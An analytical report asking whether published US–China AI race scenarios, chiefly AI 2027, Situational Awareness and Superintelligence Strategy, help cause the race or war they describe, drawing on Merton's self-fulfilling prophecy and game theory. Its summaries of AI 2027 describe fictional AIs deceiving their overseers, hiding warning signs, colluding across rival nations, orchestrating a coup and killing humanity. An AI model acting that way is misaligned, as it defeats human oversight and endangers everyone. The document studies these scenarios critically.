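# Do published scenarios of a US–China AI race and war help bring that war about?

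## The charge and the scenarios it is aimed at

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and since 2024 several writers have published widely read accounts of where their rivalry could lead. In these accounts the two countries compete to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything, and the competition can end in war. A race scenario is a published, dated story or detailed forecast of this kind. The race narrative is the broader claim that the two countries are in an AI race that one of them must win, and many people repeat it without having read any scenario. Critics accuse these writers of helping to cause the race, and perhaps the war, that they describe.

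In its strong form, the charge is that writers who present a US–China race to superintelligence as the default future give American officials a reason to start one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not yet appear bent on such a race and that so far only Washington promotes the story of one. If American officials act on that story, they may "goad Beijing into a contest". The United States could lose it, the rivalry could turn into a nuclear war, or both countries could lose control of the AI they had hurried to build.

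Defenders reply that the danger exists without the scenarios, because companies and two distrustful governments have their own reasons to compete. They add that a country that refuses to think about a race in advance will meet it unprepared. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) compares its scenario to the American military's exercises simulating a conflict over Taiwan, and few people suppose that officers run those exercises to start one. A frightening forecast may even lead people to avoid what it depicts. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Saffron Huang, who works on the societal impacts of AI, recounts a similar answer from Daniel Kokotajlo. He said that he and his co-authors did not want a self-fulfilling prophecy, and thought a broad public conversation better than leaving a handful of powerful people to pull strings.

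### Why a lead in AI could start a war

Both sides assume that the winner of such a race might gain a great deal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Once it exists, AI systems could take over AI research, each generation helping to build a better one, and superintelligence might follow quickly. Researchers call this feedback an intelligence explosion. If it happens, a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Some analysts doubt that a lead would become decisive. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence, and others' view that espionage would soon erase any advantage.

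States that feared a rival was about to gain decisive power have gone to war to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the United States or China would do so over AI. Both countries have nuclear weapons, a cyberattack might not destroy the other side's AI programme, and policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. If that disbelief helps to keep officials from starting a preventive war, a persuasive scenario weakens the restraint. But it would also make them take the risk of AI escaping human control more seriously, so its net effect could be to make war either more or less likely.

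War could come even if no state seeks dominance. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, and the first takes that response as confirmation of its fears. AI makes the problem worse because, unlike planes or missiles, it is hard to count, and outsiders cannot precisely measure how capable a rival's systems are. Each side has to guess, and a detailed account of the other's intentions can influence that guess.

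### The three texts

Leopold Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him from its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superhuman AI. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) describes it as a book-sized manuscript that rests on the claim that AGI is imminent. A reading list at Aalborg University gives one of its headings as "Whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage". Aschenbrenner wants the United States to compete hard for that lead, partly so that it has time to make the technology safe.

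*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, a prominent AI safety advocate; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, a company with a defence contract. It is a policy paper with no plot, so it belongs to the race narrative more than to the race scenarios. It proposes a doctrine modelled on mutually assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares strike first. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build a destabilising superintelligence.

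*AI 2027* is the only one of the three that reads as a story. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, released it at the start of April 2025, and the Malaysian newspaper The Star covered it within days in *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and China, some months behind, steals its best model. Signs then appear that the AI has goals of its own, and a committee of company and government officials must choose between slowing down and racing on. The scenario has an ending for each choice, with people keeping control if the committee slows down and the AI killing all humans if it races on. *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. It gave 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, with median estimates somewhat later.

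The United States and China make a deal in both endings of AI 2027 and do not go to war with each other. In the race ending, the AIs on both sides are secretly working for themselves, so the deal is worthless. War appears as a possible alternative in the summary, which lists "war, a deal, or effective surrender" as the ways such a race can end. A critic who blames AI 2027 for making war more likely must be objecting to its premise that the two countries will race, since they do not fight each other in the plot.

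### An older complaint

People were objecting to talk of an AI race well before any of these texts appeared. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would rule the world, and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030. That November two Cambridge researchers finished a short paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018). It distinguished the race narrative from an actual race, which later debate often confuses, and considered the risks of both. Developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and conflict might become more likely. The paper also considered how researchers could respond and how to describe the rush to build powerful AI in ways that encourage collaboration.

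*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) conceded that the rhetoric also reflected real shifts in strategy, as companies fought over a small pool of talented researchers and governments announced national ambitions. Later writers sometimes leave this out, but talk that follows a real change cannot be the whole cause of it. The paper found an audience early and shared the best-paper award at that year's AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society.

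*Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, repeated the warning about "arms race" language, and Katja Grace's *AI Is Not an Arms Race* followed in 2023. More critics wrote after *Situational Awareness*. Grace Werner, Garrison Lovely, and Corin Katzke with Gideon Futerman published in 2024, followed in 2025 by Anton Leicht, Huang with Jessica Dai, and Leonard Dung with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum. In 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung published in the autumn.

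### Merton's bank

The charge centres on the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", which the sociologist Robert Merton explains with an invented case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). It is 1932, and the Last National Bank is flourishing. One Wednesday its president notices two dozen factory workers queuing for the tellers, although their payday is Saturday. A false rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. No bank can repay all its depositors at once, and the sight of the queue brings more of them. By the end of Thursday the bank really is insolvent.

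Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false when people first hold it, a condition that is dropped when the phrase is used loosely. If the bank had been bankrupt on Tuesday, the rumour would have been correct and the depositors would have been sensible to withdraw their money. Merton's second example is close to the subject of this report. Two nations believe war between them is inevitable, and each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, until the expectation helps to produce the war.

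So the charge requires that a scenario spread a false belief as well as influence events. The claim about China is a better candidate for that belief than the claim that superintelligence may arrive soon, which is mostly about technology. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese leader has tried to avoid a big push for AI and gives way only in mid-2026, when hawks in the party insist that the country can no longer ignore the growing race. In this story, China reacts to American progress, which is very nearly what the critics fear. The critics disagree with *AI 2027* over whether publishing the story adds to the pressure.

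A further difficulty is that Beijing may not have made up its mind. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, discusses police who attack an unruly crowd, which then fights back. There may be no answer to whether the crowd was peaceful to begin with, so Biggs asks instead whether it would have gone home if the police had held back. For Biggs, the starting belief may be either false or arbitrary, where "arbitrary" means that a different belief would have created a different reality. The critics can meet this standard more easily than Merton's, and it is probably fairer, since a government's intentions about a technology that does not yet exist are hardly a settled fact like a bank's balance sheet.

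Critics also have different prophecies in mind. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht worries about decisions on AI moving from civilian and commercial circles to the national security establishment. He argues that so many people describe this shift as certain that companies, campaigners and think tanks adapt to it in advance, and so bring it about. This can happen entirely within Washington, without any action by China. Huang makes a broader complaint, that a forecast by people with impressive credentials makes readers feel that the future simply happens to them. A prophecy of an arms race between two states needs more causal steps to fulfil itself than either of these.

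### Four steps, and what could prove them

| Step | Merton's bank | The charge against race scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Depositors come to think the bank is insolvent | Readers come to think China is racing for superintelligence, or will |
| Policy | They withdraw their money | Washington races, builds up its arms or gives up on agreements |
| Response | Other depositors see the queue and join it | Beijing notices and does the same |
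| Apparent confirmation | The bank fails and the rumour looks true | The Chinese build-up looks like proof that the scenario was right |

This chain leads only to a race, and war would require something more. The obvious candidate is Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is a source of tension for other reasons too. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to lead to fighting.

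Surveys and experiments bear on the first step. A researcher can show a race message to one randomly chosen group and not to another, then compare their opinions. Biggs regards experiments as the strongest proof that a belief has effects, and treats their results as a lower bound because beliefs are hard to manipulate and subjects often suspect a trick. There is some reason to expect an effect. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team chose to write a scenario partly because a story feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. But a survey of the public reveals little about the few dozen officials whose beliefs matter most.

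The evidence on policy comes from official documents, congressional testimony and lobbying records. These can show that an official cited a scenario, or who pressed it on them, but they are poor evidence that it changed a decision, since people also cite texts to justify what they have already decided. Biggs raises this doubt about Merton's main application of the self-fulfilling prophecy, racial discrimination in American schools. He asks whether a belief in Black inferiority led whites to deny Black children a decent education or merely excused a hatred they already felt. Economic historians studying bank failures face a parallel problem. They test whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks can predict its failure, and attribute only the unexplained part to panic. Anyone assessing race scenarios likewise has to account for commercial pressure and the older rivalry between the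 two countries before attributing an effect to the scenarios.

The evidence on whether Beijing responded is in what Chinese officials and researchers have written and what the state has paid for. Game theory and the study of security dilemmas help with the prior question of when a response would make sense. Chinese leaders could respond to American policy without having heard of *AI 2027*. They could also read an American scenario as a statement of American intentions and react to it before Washington has done anything.

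The last step is the most likely to mislead. Merton calls the result a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right. If China does begin an all-out push for superintelligence, that would be consistent both with the scenarios having caused it and with their having been right about China all along. Earlier war scenarios, whose outcomes historians already know, offer some help with this problem, but only by analogy. The opposite outcome is no easier to interpret. Merton mentions in a footnote the "suicidal prophecy", now more often called self-defeating, which changes people's behaviour so that it does not come true. If neither a race nor a war happens, the scenario writers can say that the warning worked, and their critics can say that there was never anything to warn about.

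## What the scenarios say about racing, and how their authors answer

The three texts disagree about whether the United States should race. Aschenbrenner wants it to win by a wide margin. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to win outright, and in *AI 2027* a decision to keep racing ends with everyone dead. The texts also differ over how much of the danger comes from China and whether a deal could remove it, so the charge fits some much better than others.

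### Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead

Aschenbrenner's chapter on China in *Situational Awareness*, *The Free World Must Prevail*, opens with Churchill's remark that the story of the human race is war, and soon concludes that "the United States must win". His whole case rests on the claim that superintelligence differs from other military technologies. A country that falls behind on stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere, but he thinks it could not do so with superintelligence, because billions of automated scientists would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

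Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a technological lead can be. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but its weapons were two or three decades behind those of the American-led coalition. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and a few months might be enough if AI began improving itself very quickly.

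He also thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, using better sensors to find submarines and swarms of tiny drones to sabotage launchers. Fearon uses his argument about countermeasures to dispute this kind of claim. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis, so the claim matters even if it is wrong. A Chinese official who read the chapter would learn that a well-known American writer expects superintelligence to let its owner disarm a nuclear power, and wants the owner to be the United States.

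In the chapter, written in mid-2024, Aschenbrenner says China has not yet joined the race. He judges Chinese models to be at best level with those of second-tier American labs, and expects an all-out effort only once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". He thinks China could then catch up by building data centres and power plants faster than the United States and by stealing algorithms from poorly guarded American companies. He admits that he does not know the Party's intentions and that it might bungle the effort or overregulate AI, but he still wants Americans to plan for China to try as hard as it can.

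This assumption is hard to test against Merton's definition, since Aschenbrenner adopts it as a precaution. The precaution has a drawback, because he expects American progress itself to rouse Beijing, through soaring AI revenues and trillion-dollar computing clusters. He takes this as a reason to hurry and tighten security at the labs, but someone worried about a security dilemma could take it as a reason to slow down.

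Aschenbrenner is as afraid of a close race as his critics are. With a lead of only two months, he writes, the United States would almost certainly rush through an intelligence explosion with no time to check whether it could control the results. With a two-year lead, it could spend six months on safety and still be ahead, which he calls "cashing in" part of the lead. But the plan can work for only one country, and if Chinese leaders reason the same way, each side pushes harder and neither gets the margin it wanted. Part of his answer is that China's best chance of keeping up depends on theft, which better security could prevent, but he also believes that China may build more than the United States can.

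Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty, which he calls "fanciful". He argues that a government that took the dangers of superintelligence seriously would also see that being a few months behind could mean staying behind for good, so each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. He points to the poor record of climate treaties, and he considers climate a much easier problem. He would have the United States secure its lead first and then use it to impose safety rules on everyone else. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which Washington, backed by its military power, offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb. That regime let the Soviet Union and China keep their arsenals, whereas his version would have China accept terms from a rival that had already won.

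### What the country in second place would do

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country losing the race would fear both domination by the winner and the chance that the winner would lose control of its AI. They therefore expect it to sabotage the leading project, by cyberattack or, if that failed, by striking data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They oppose a crash American programme to reach superintelligence first because they think it would provoke such an attack, even though it would be meant to make one impossible.

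They therefore see any state's bid for dominance as the danger, including an American one. They want the United States to compete with China in making chips and in using AI in its economy and armed forces, but they don't call for a sprint to superintelligence. Their doctrine could still lead to war, because each government would have to guess which foreign projects had become dangerous enough to attack. A wrong guess could start the war that the threat of attack was supposed to prevent.

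*AI 2027* uses this idea early in its slowdown ending. In December 2027, China considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown, and a footnote there cites the paper's comparison with nuclear deterrence.

### How fear of China defeats the warnings

In *AI 2027*, China commits the theft that Aschenbrenner only warns about. In February 2027, its spies copy Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in small pieces from about 25 servers. The transfer takes less than two hours. The US President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the fictional company leading China's AI effort, and both sides move military forces around Taiwan.

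The theft keeps China in the race, but still behind. DeepCent works at about half OpenBrain's speed because it has far fewer chips. By August, officials in Washington are discussing what an AI arms control treaty might contain, but they prefer to extend the American lead, and they ask the Pentagon to plan strikes on Chinese data centres. China has more to gain from a treaty because it is losing, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

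In September, OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. They ask to shelve the model until they know more. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. The company's leaders worry that a pause would give China the lead "and with it, control over the future". A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo, and in October the joint committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to shelve Agent-4.

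In the race ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. By November DeepCent is three months behind. The Chinese leader offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, partly because his own safety researchers have frightened him. Most Americans want their government to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that the country shouldn't stop when it is winning, and he agrees.

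Agent-5 then tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons with AI, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States. Each government gives its AIs control over new weapons and factories to avoid falling behind. In 2029 the two AIs arrange the sham peace, which replaces them both with a single system loyal to neither country. In mid-2030 that system kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

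This ending is close to the critics' argument, and a reader who takes it as a reason to race harder has misread it. Within the plot, the race story causes much of the harm, since, according to the summary of *AI 2027*, the AI uses the contest with China "as an excuse" to get people to deploy it more widely. The American lead turns out to be worthless because the leading system does not work for Americans. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, reads it the same way in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, describing an arms race that pushes both countries to cut corners on safety.

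### The ending in which America wins

The slowdown ending gives critics more to object to. In it, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain's staff cut the links between the copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut it down and build a weaker model, Safer-1, whose reasoning humans can read. Safer-1 makes AI research only 20 times faster, while Agent-4 could make it 70 times faster.

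The United States loses its lead by slowing down, and by December 2027 the two countries' systems are about equally capable. But it still has an advantage in hardware. The President has used emergency powers, with the agreement of the companies' chiefs, to shut down the projects of the five next-largest American AI companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain now has half of the world's total, five times as much as DeepCent. In this story, the United States can be cautious because the government can make up for the delay with chips.

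China again asks for a mutual slowdown. Diplomats consider a joint pause, a shared international project and an inspection agency. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think verification could work. Inspectors could confirm that both sides had switched off their chips, for example, or tamper-resistant devices could report what each chip was doing. In the story, neither government wants to appear to give in or quite trusts the other's promises, so they do nothing.

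In February 2028 a later model, Safer-3, sets out three strategies for the President. The United States could hold back and let China overtake it, race for outright victory and risk war, or compromise. He chooses the second, which *AI 2027* sums up as "We win, they lose". The strategy works. The Chinese AI does not share its government's aims, and in July it secretly offers to betray Beijing for a share of the resources of space. The two systems write a public treaty that hides their real bargain. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years. Democratic elections follow, and countries join a world government that is plainly under American control.

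A Chinese official reading this American scenario would see that its best outcome includes the overthrow of the Chinese government. The American AI becomes trustworthy and the Chinese one does not, so in this scenario making AI safe also means letting America win. The President also chooses the option he was told could lead to nuclear war, and nothing bad happens as a result.

The plot gives a reason for the difference between the two AIs that has little to do with Chinese malice. DeepCent suspects that its model has the same fault as Agent-4, but it has few safety experts and cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a fix that everyone hopes will work. The same pressure destroys OpenBrain in the race ending. If China had held most of the world's chips, the roles might well have been reversed.

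American victory also has a drawback in *AI 2027*, because it leaves a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials in control of the most powerful AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors leave open whether the committee ever gives up that power. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later scenario from the same team, describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. In that later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China strike a verified deal instead.

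The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published *Thoughts on AI 2027* in a series for its staff's personal opinions. The author praises the scenario, calls its race ending the only realistic one, and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. A reader who accepts this should ignore the American victory in the slowdown ending and keep the warning in the race ending. The author likewise argues that if humanity's best hope is for superintelligence to arrive decades from now, people should push hard to delay it.

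The same response only partly supports the view that *AI 2027* exaggerates China's part. The MIRI author doubts that China will suddenly "wake up". Its leaders seem content to follow closely behind and would probably not use valuable spies to steal a model as early as February 2027. Yet the author expects fiercer competition than *AI 2027* depicts. China could be level or even ahead by August 2027, and Taiwan could be under blockade by then.

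### Forecasts and advice

Kokotajlo and his co-authors deny that they are encouraging anyone to race. They state in the introduction that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is accuracy. In a footnote to that passage, they write that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. "We emphatically are not doing this", they add, and they say they hope that the events they describe will not happen.

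Their account of how they worked supports the denial. They wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next, then threw it away and started again, many times. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards, to show how humans might keep control from the same starting point. They reject many of the characters' choices in both endings, although they think the committee is right to slow down. They also offered prizes for rival scenarios.

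They published because they believe superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade and that society is nowhere near ready. They also thought hardly anyone had even tried to describe a plausible path to superintelligence. On this reasoning, officials who have heard only vague warnings will not recognize the moment when a company asks them to ignore a safety memo because China is close behind, and a story can show them that moment in advance.

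All this is good evidence of what they intended, but much weaker evidence of how the scenario affects its readers. A prophecy can fulfill itself without anyone intending it to, as in Merton's example, where nobody set out to break the bank. Some of the disclaimers are also easy to miss. The explanation that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation is in a fold-out box on the website and in an appendix to the PDF, and people who know the story only from a summary or a video may never see it.

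Critics made this objection to *Situational Awareness* before *AI 2027* existed. Under *Former OpenAI Superalignment Researcher*, a forum post that shared Aschenbrenner's essays in 2024, one commenter warned that "maps pull the territory". The commenter agreed with many of the essays' observations but thought that both their dangers and their solutions led towards catastrophe. Aschenbrenner seemed to expect this criticism and answer that he was only being realistic, which the commenter did not accept. *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and argues that his account of national security makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

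The objection is harder to make against *AI 2027*, in which racing ends badly, but one critic made it in an online exchange with the scenario's defenders. The critic argued that most of the text is a thriller about an arms race with a Chinese company, so readers come away worried about China, whatever the writers intended. As evidence, the critic cited Vice President JD Vance, who has read the scenario. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might continue while America stopped.

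The defenders drew the opposite lesson from the same interview. They replied that Vance would have worried about China anyway, because Washington has treated new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade. They were struck that a vice president had not rejected a pause out of hand. From the interview, we can tell that Vance took in both the race and the danger of losing control, but one answer cannot settle the dispute because we don't know what he would have said if he had never read the scenario.

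Aschenbrenner cannot use the same defence, because he often gives advice in the form of a forecast. The chapter summaries in the *Situational Awareness* post on his blog, For Our Posterity, predict that the American government will wake up and have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. An official could read that as a prediction to check or as an instruction to follow. *AI 2027* disclaims this mixture of forecast and advice in its footnote.

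### Which text the charge fits

*Situational Awareness* fits the critics' concern best. Aschenbrenner asks Americans to assume an all-out Chinese effort, urges them to stay far ahead of it, and advises against relying on a treaty. If officials acted on all three, they would do what the critics fear, and China's response would seem to prove him right. His concern for safety is sincere and a serious reason to want a long lead, but it does not change how the policy would look from Beijing.

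The charge fits *Superintelligence Strategy* poorly, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue against the kind of project that critics accuse such texts of promoting. If their paper makes war more likely, it would do so by getting governments used to the idea of attacking each other's data centres. Critics should argue that reasonable worry about deterrence separately.

*AI 2027* does not recommend racing, and its race ending is among the most vivid published arguments against it. But the scenario presents a Chinese push for AGI and the theft of an American model as the likely course of events, and a reader could absorb those beliefs while forgetting the warning. The slowdown ending makes this easier by rewarding an American president who refuses to compromise. The plot does show China as more open to a deal than critics tend to notice. In both endings, Beijing asks for a slowdown while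 people are still in charge, but there is no agreement until the AIs negotiate one themselves.

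## Game theory: when a prediction of war makes war likelier

*AI 2027* may leave a reader pessimistic about China. That pessimism should change what a government does in some situations but not in others. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can distinguish these situations.

### When trust decides

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. Each scores 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. The numbers are invented, but their order is plausible. Each country would most like nobody to race, and would least like to be the only one holding back.

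The better choice for American officials depends on p, the chance that Beijing holds back. If they hold back, they get 4 if Beijing does too and 0 if it races, for an average of 4p. If they race, they get 3 if Beijing holds back and 2 if it races, for an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better only if 4p is greater than 2 + p, so p has to be above 2/3.

Suppose the officials start with p at 0.75. Holding back is worth 3.0 to them and racing 2.75, so they hold back. Then a persuasive scenario about Chinese theft and ambition lowers their estimate to 0.60. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they race, although nothing has changed in Beijing and the officials would still prefer that nobody raced. Against a racing rival, Beijing gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so it races too. The gloomier estimate has come true, much as the rumour did at Merton's bank.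 The same scenario would not have changed the decision of officials who started at 0.95, because holding back is still worth more than racing after a fall to 0.80.

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) uses it as its basic model of the security dilemma. The game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. In one, both countries hold back, and in the other, both race.

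If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing averages 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p whatever p is. Even officials who are certain that Beijing will hold back earn 5 by racing and 4 by holding back too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2 each when they could have had 4 each. A scenario that lowers p changes nothing, since the officials were going to race anyway. Defenders of the scenarios who call the race a prisoner's dilemma therefore have a good answer to the critics, but that answer also means that reassuring officials about China would be useless.

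Officials in the assurance game can also stop holding back without changing their minds about China. If they come to see being left behind as worse, with a payoff of −2 instead of 0, for example, they need p to be above 4/5, and an estimate of 0.75 no longer justifies holding back. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Iraq's defeat in 1991 could have this effect on a reader who already trusted Beijing as much as he does.

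### When racing itself looks deadly

A scenario can also change how much readers expect to gain from racing. Suppose it persuades officials that racing will probably end in a loss of control, so that racing alone is worth only 1 and racing when the other country also races is worth 0.5. Racing is then worth 0.5 + 0.5p on average, and holding back is better whenever p is above 1/7.

| | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game, racing deadly |
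|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race alone | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of rival's restraint needed | above 2/3 | no chance is high enough | above 1/7 |

A scenario can make China look less trustworthy and still make restraint more attractive. A reader of *AI 2027* might lower p from 0.75 to 0.60 because of the theft and accept the deadlier scores because of the race ending. For that reader, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing only 0.8.

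The worse people think disaster would be, the less likely it has to be to turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates this threshold for a game in which the winner of the race may lose control of its AI. If disaster is as bad as victory is good, its probability must exceed 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. Fear of losing to a rival raises the trust that each side needs, as in the example above, but it doesn't change the threshold, so it cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

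The deadlier scores help only if both countries accept them. Suppose Washington does, but Beijing still believes that racing alone is worth 5. Beijing will then race whatever it expects Washington to do. If Washington knows this, it puts p at zero. Racing then earns it 0.5 and holding back earns it 0, so it races too, even though it believes the race is deadly.

Suppose next that both governments accept the deadlier scores, but Beijing does not know that Washington does. Beijing expects Washington to race, so it races too. To avoid this, each government has to believe that racing is deadly, know that the other believes it, and know that the other knows this. A published scenario can help create this shared knowledge better than a secret briefing can, because officials in each capital can assume that the other side has seen it. But they cannot assume that the other side drew the same lesson,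 given how the slowdown ending would look from Beijing.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the term "misunderstanding" for this kind of uncertainty, in which one side doesn't know what the other has perceived or how far the other trusts it. Their example is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House. Most Americans thought the visit was consistent with the status quo, but China saw it as a significant escalation. In their model of a long rivalry, a single misread action can start an extended conflict because the side that acted doesn't know that the other misread it. Such conflicts can remain fairly likely even when misreadings are very rare.

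### How a little fear spreads

So far p has been a number in officials' heads. Each side's estimate of the other also depends on how frightened it thinks the other is. Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* retells the economist Thomas Schelling's story of a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants a gunfight, but each suspects that the other might shoot first, or might expect him to.

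Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, model this as two leaders who each choose a peaceful action or a hawkish one, such as buying new weapons or entering disputed territory. The hawkish action has a drawback whose size varies between leaders and is hidden from the rival. A leader gains by being the only hawk but loses more by being the only one to stay peaceful.

Suppose the gain is 1, the loss is 12, and each leader's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Only the tenth of leaders whose cost is below 1 would act hawkishly towards a rival they knew to be peaceful. For a leader whose cost is 2, staying peaceful carries a one-in-ten chance of losing 12, an average loss of 1.2. Acting hawkishly costs 2 but brings an average gain of 0.9, a net loss of 1.1, so fear of a hawkish rival makes this leader hawkish too.

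Every leader can work this out about every other. The share of leaders who might be hawks is now 21%, which frightens some leaders with slightly higher costs into acting hawkishly too. The share then rises to 33%, 46%, 61% and eventually everyone. Both leaders act hawkishly, although each had a 90% chance of preferring peace with a peaceful rival. If the loss is 8 instead of 12, the spiral stops at a third of leaders, because those whose cost is above 8 would stay peaceful even against a hawk. A story that makes a few more Chinese leaders look like born hawks strengthens the spiral, and one that persuades some leaders that racing is worse than losing helps to stop it.

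Baliga and Sjöström find that the rivals can almost entirely stop the spiral by talking to each other, even though either could lie without penalty, as long as born hawks are rare enough. Their later paper, *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), adds an outsider, an extremist who sends a public message to both sides. When each side's hawkishness increases the other's, a hawkish extremist can make both more aggressive, but a dovish one cannot calm them.

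That model does not fit Kokotajlo and his co-authors very well, because its hawkish extremist is trying to cause a conflict. It better fits a lobbyist with an interest in confrontation. The dovish extremist also differs from the writer of a warning about AI, who hopes to change what readers think a race is worth.

Baliga and Sjöström take an example from Thucydides. The island state of Corcyra was in a local conflict with Corinth, an ally of Sparta, and wanted help from Athens. Its envoys won Athens over by arguing that war with Sparta was coming anyway, so Athens had better move first. Corinthian diplomats, who also needed a powerful ally, scolded the Spartans in much the same terms for waiting. In Thucydides' account, neither Athens nor Sparta wanted the war, but each became convinced that it was imminent, and they went to war.

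### Two models of the race

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept the two assumptions that the case for racing needs. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, concerned above all with survival, and aware of what superintelligence could do. They argue that a race under these assumptions would be catastrophic.

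Katzke and Futerman, like Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, think that a rival might attack the leading project before it was finished. They consider three ways the leader could avoid an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The leader might hide its project, but data centres and power use are hard to conceal. Or the rival might think it could win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spare time for safety. Better protection against spies would not solve the problem either, since a rival that could not steal the technology would have more reason to attack.

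Loss of control also becomes more dangerous, because an AI that can defeat any army could defeat its owner's army. Katzke and Futerman think it becomes more likely too, because AI would have to improve extremely fast for one country to gain such a lead. If people did keep control, the few who had it could overpower the rest of their country, which would end the democracy that an American project was supposed to protect.

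Their illustrative scores are 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race. If racing alone scores 2 and holding back alone scores 0, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival also holds back is above 1/9. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) They conclude that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

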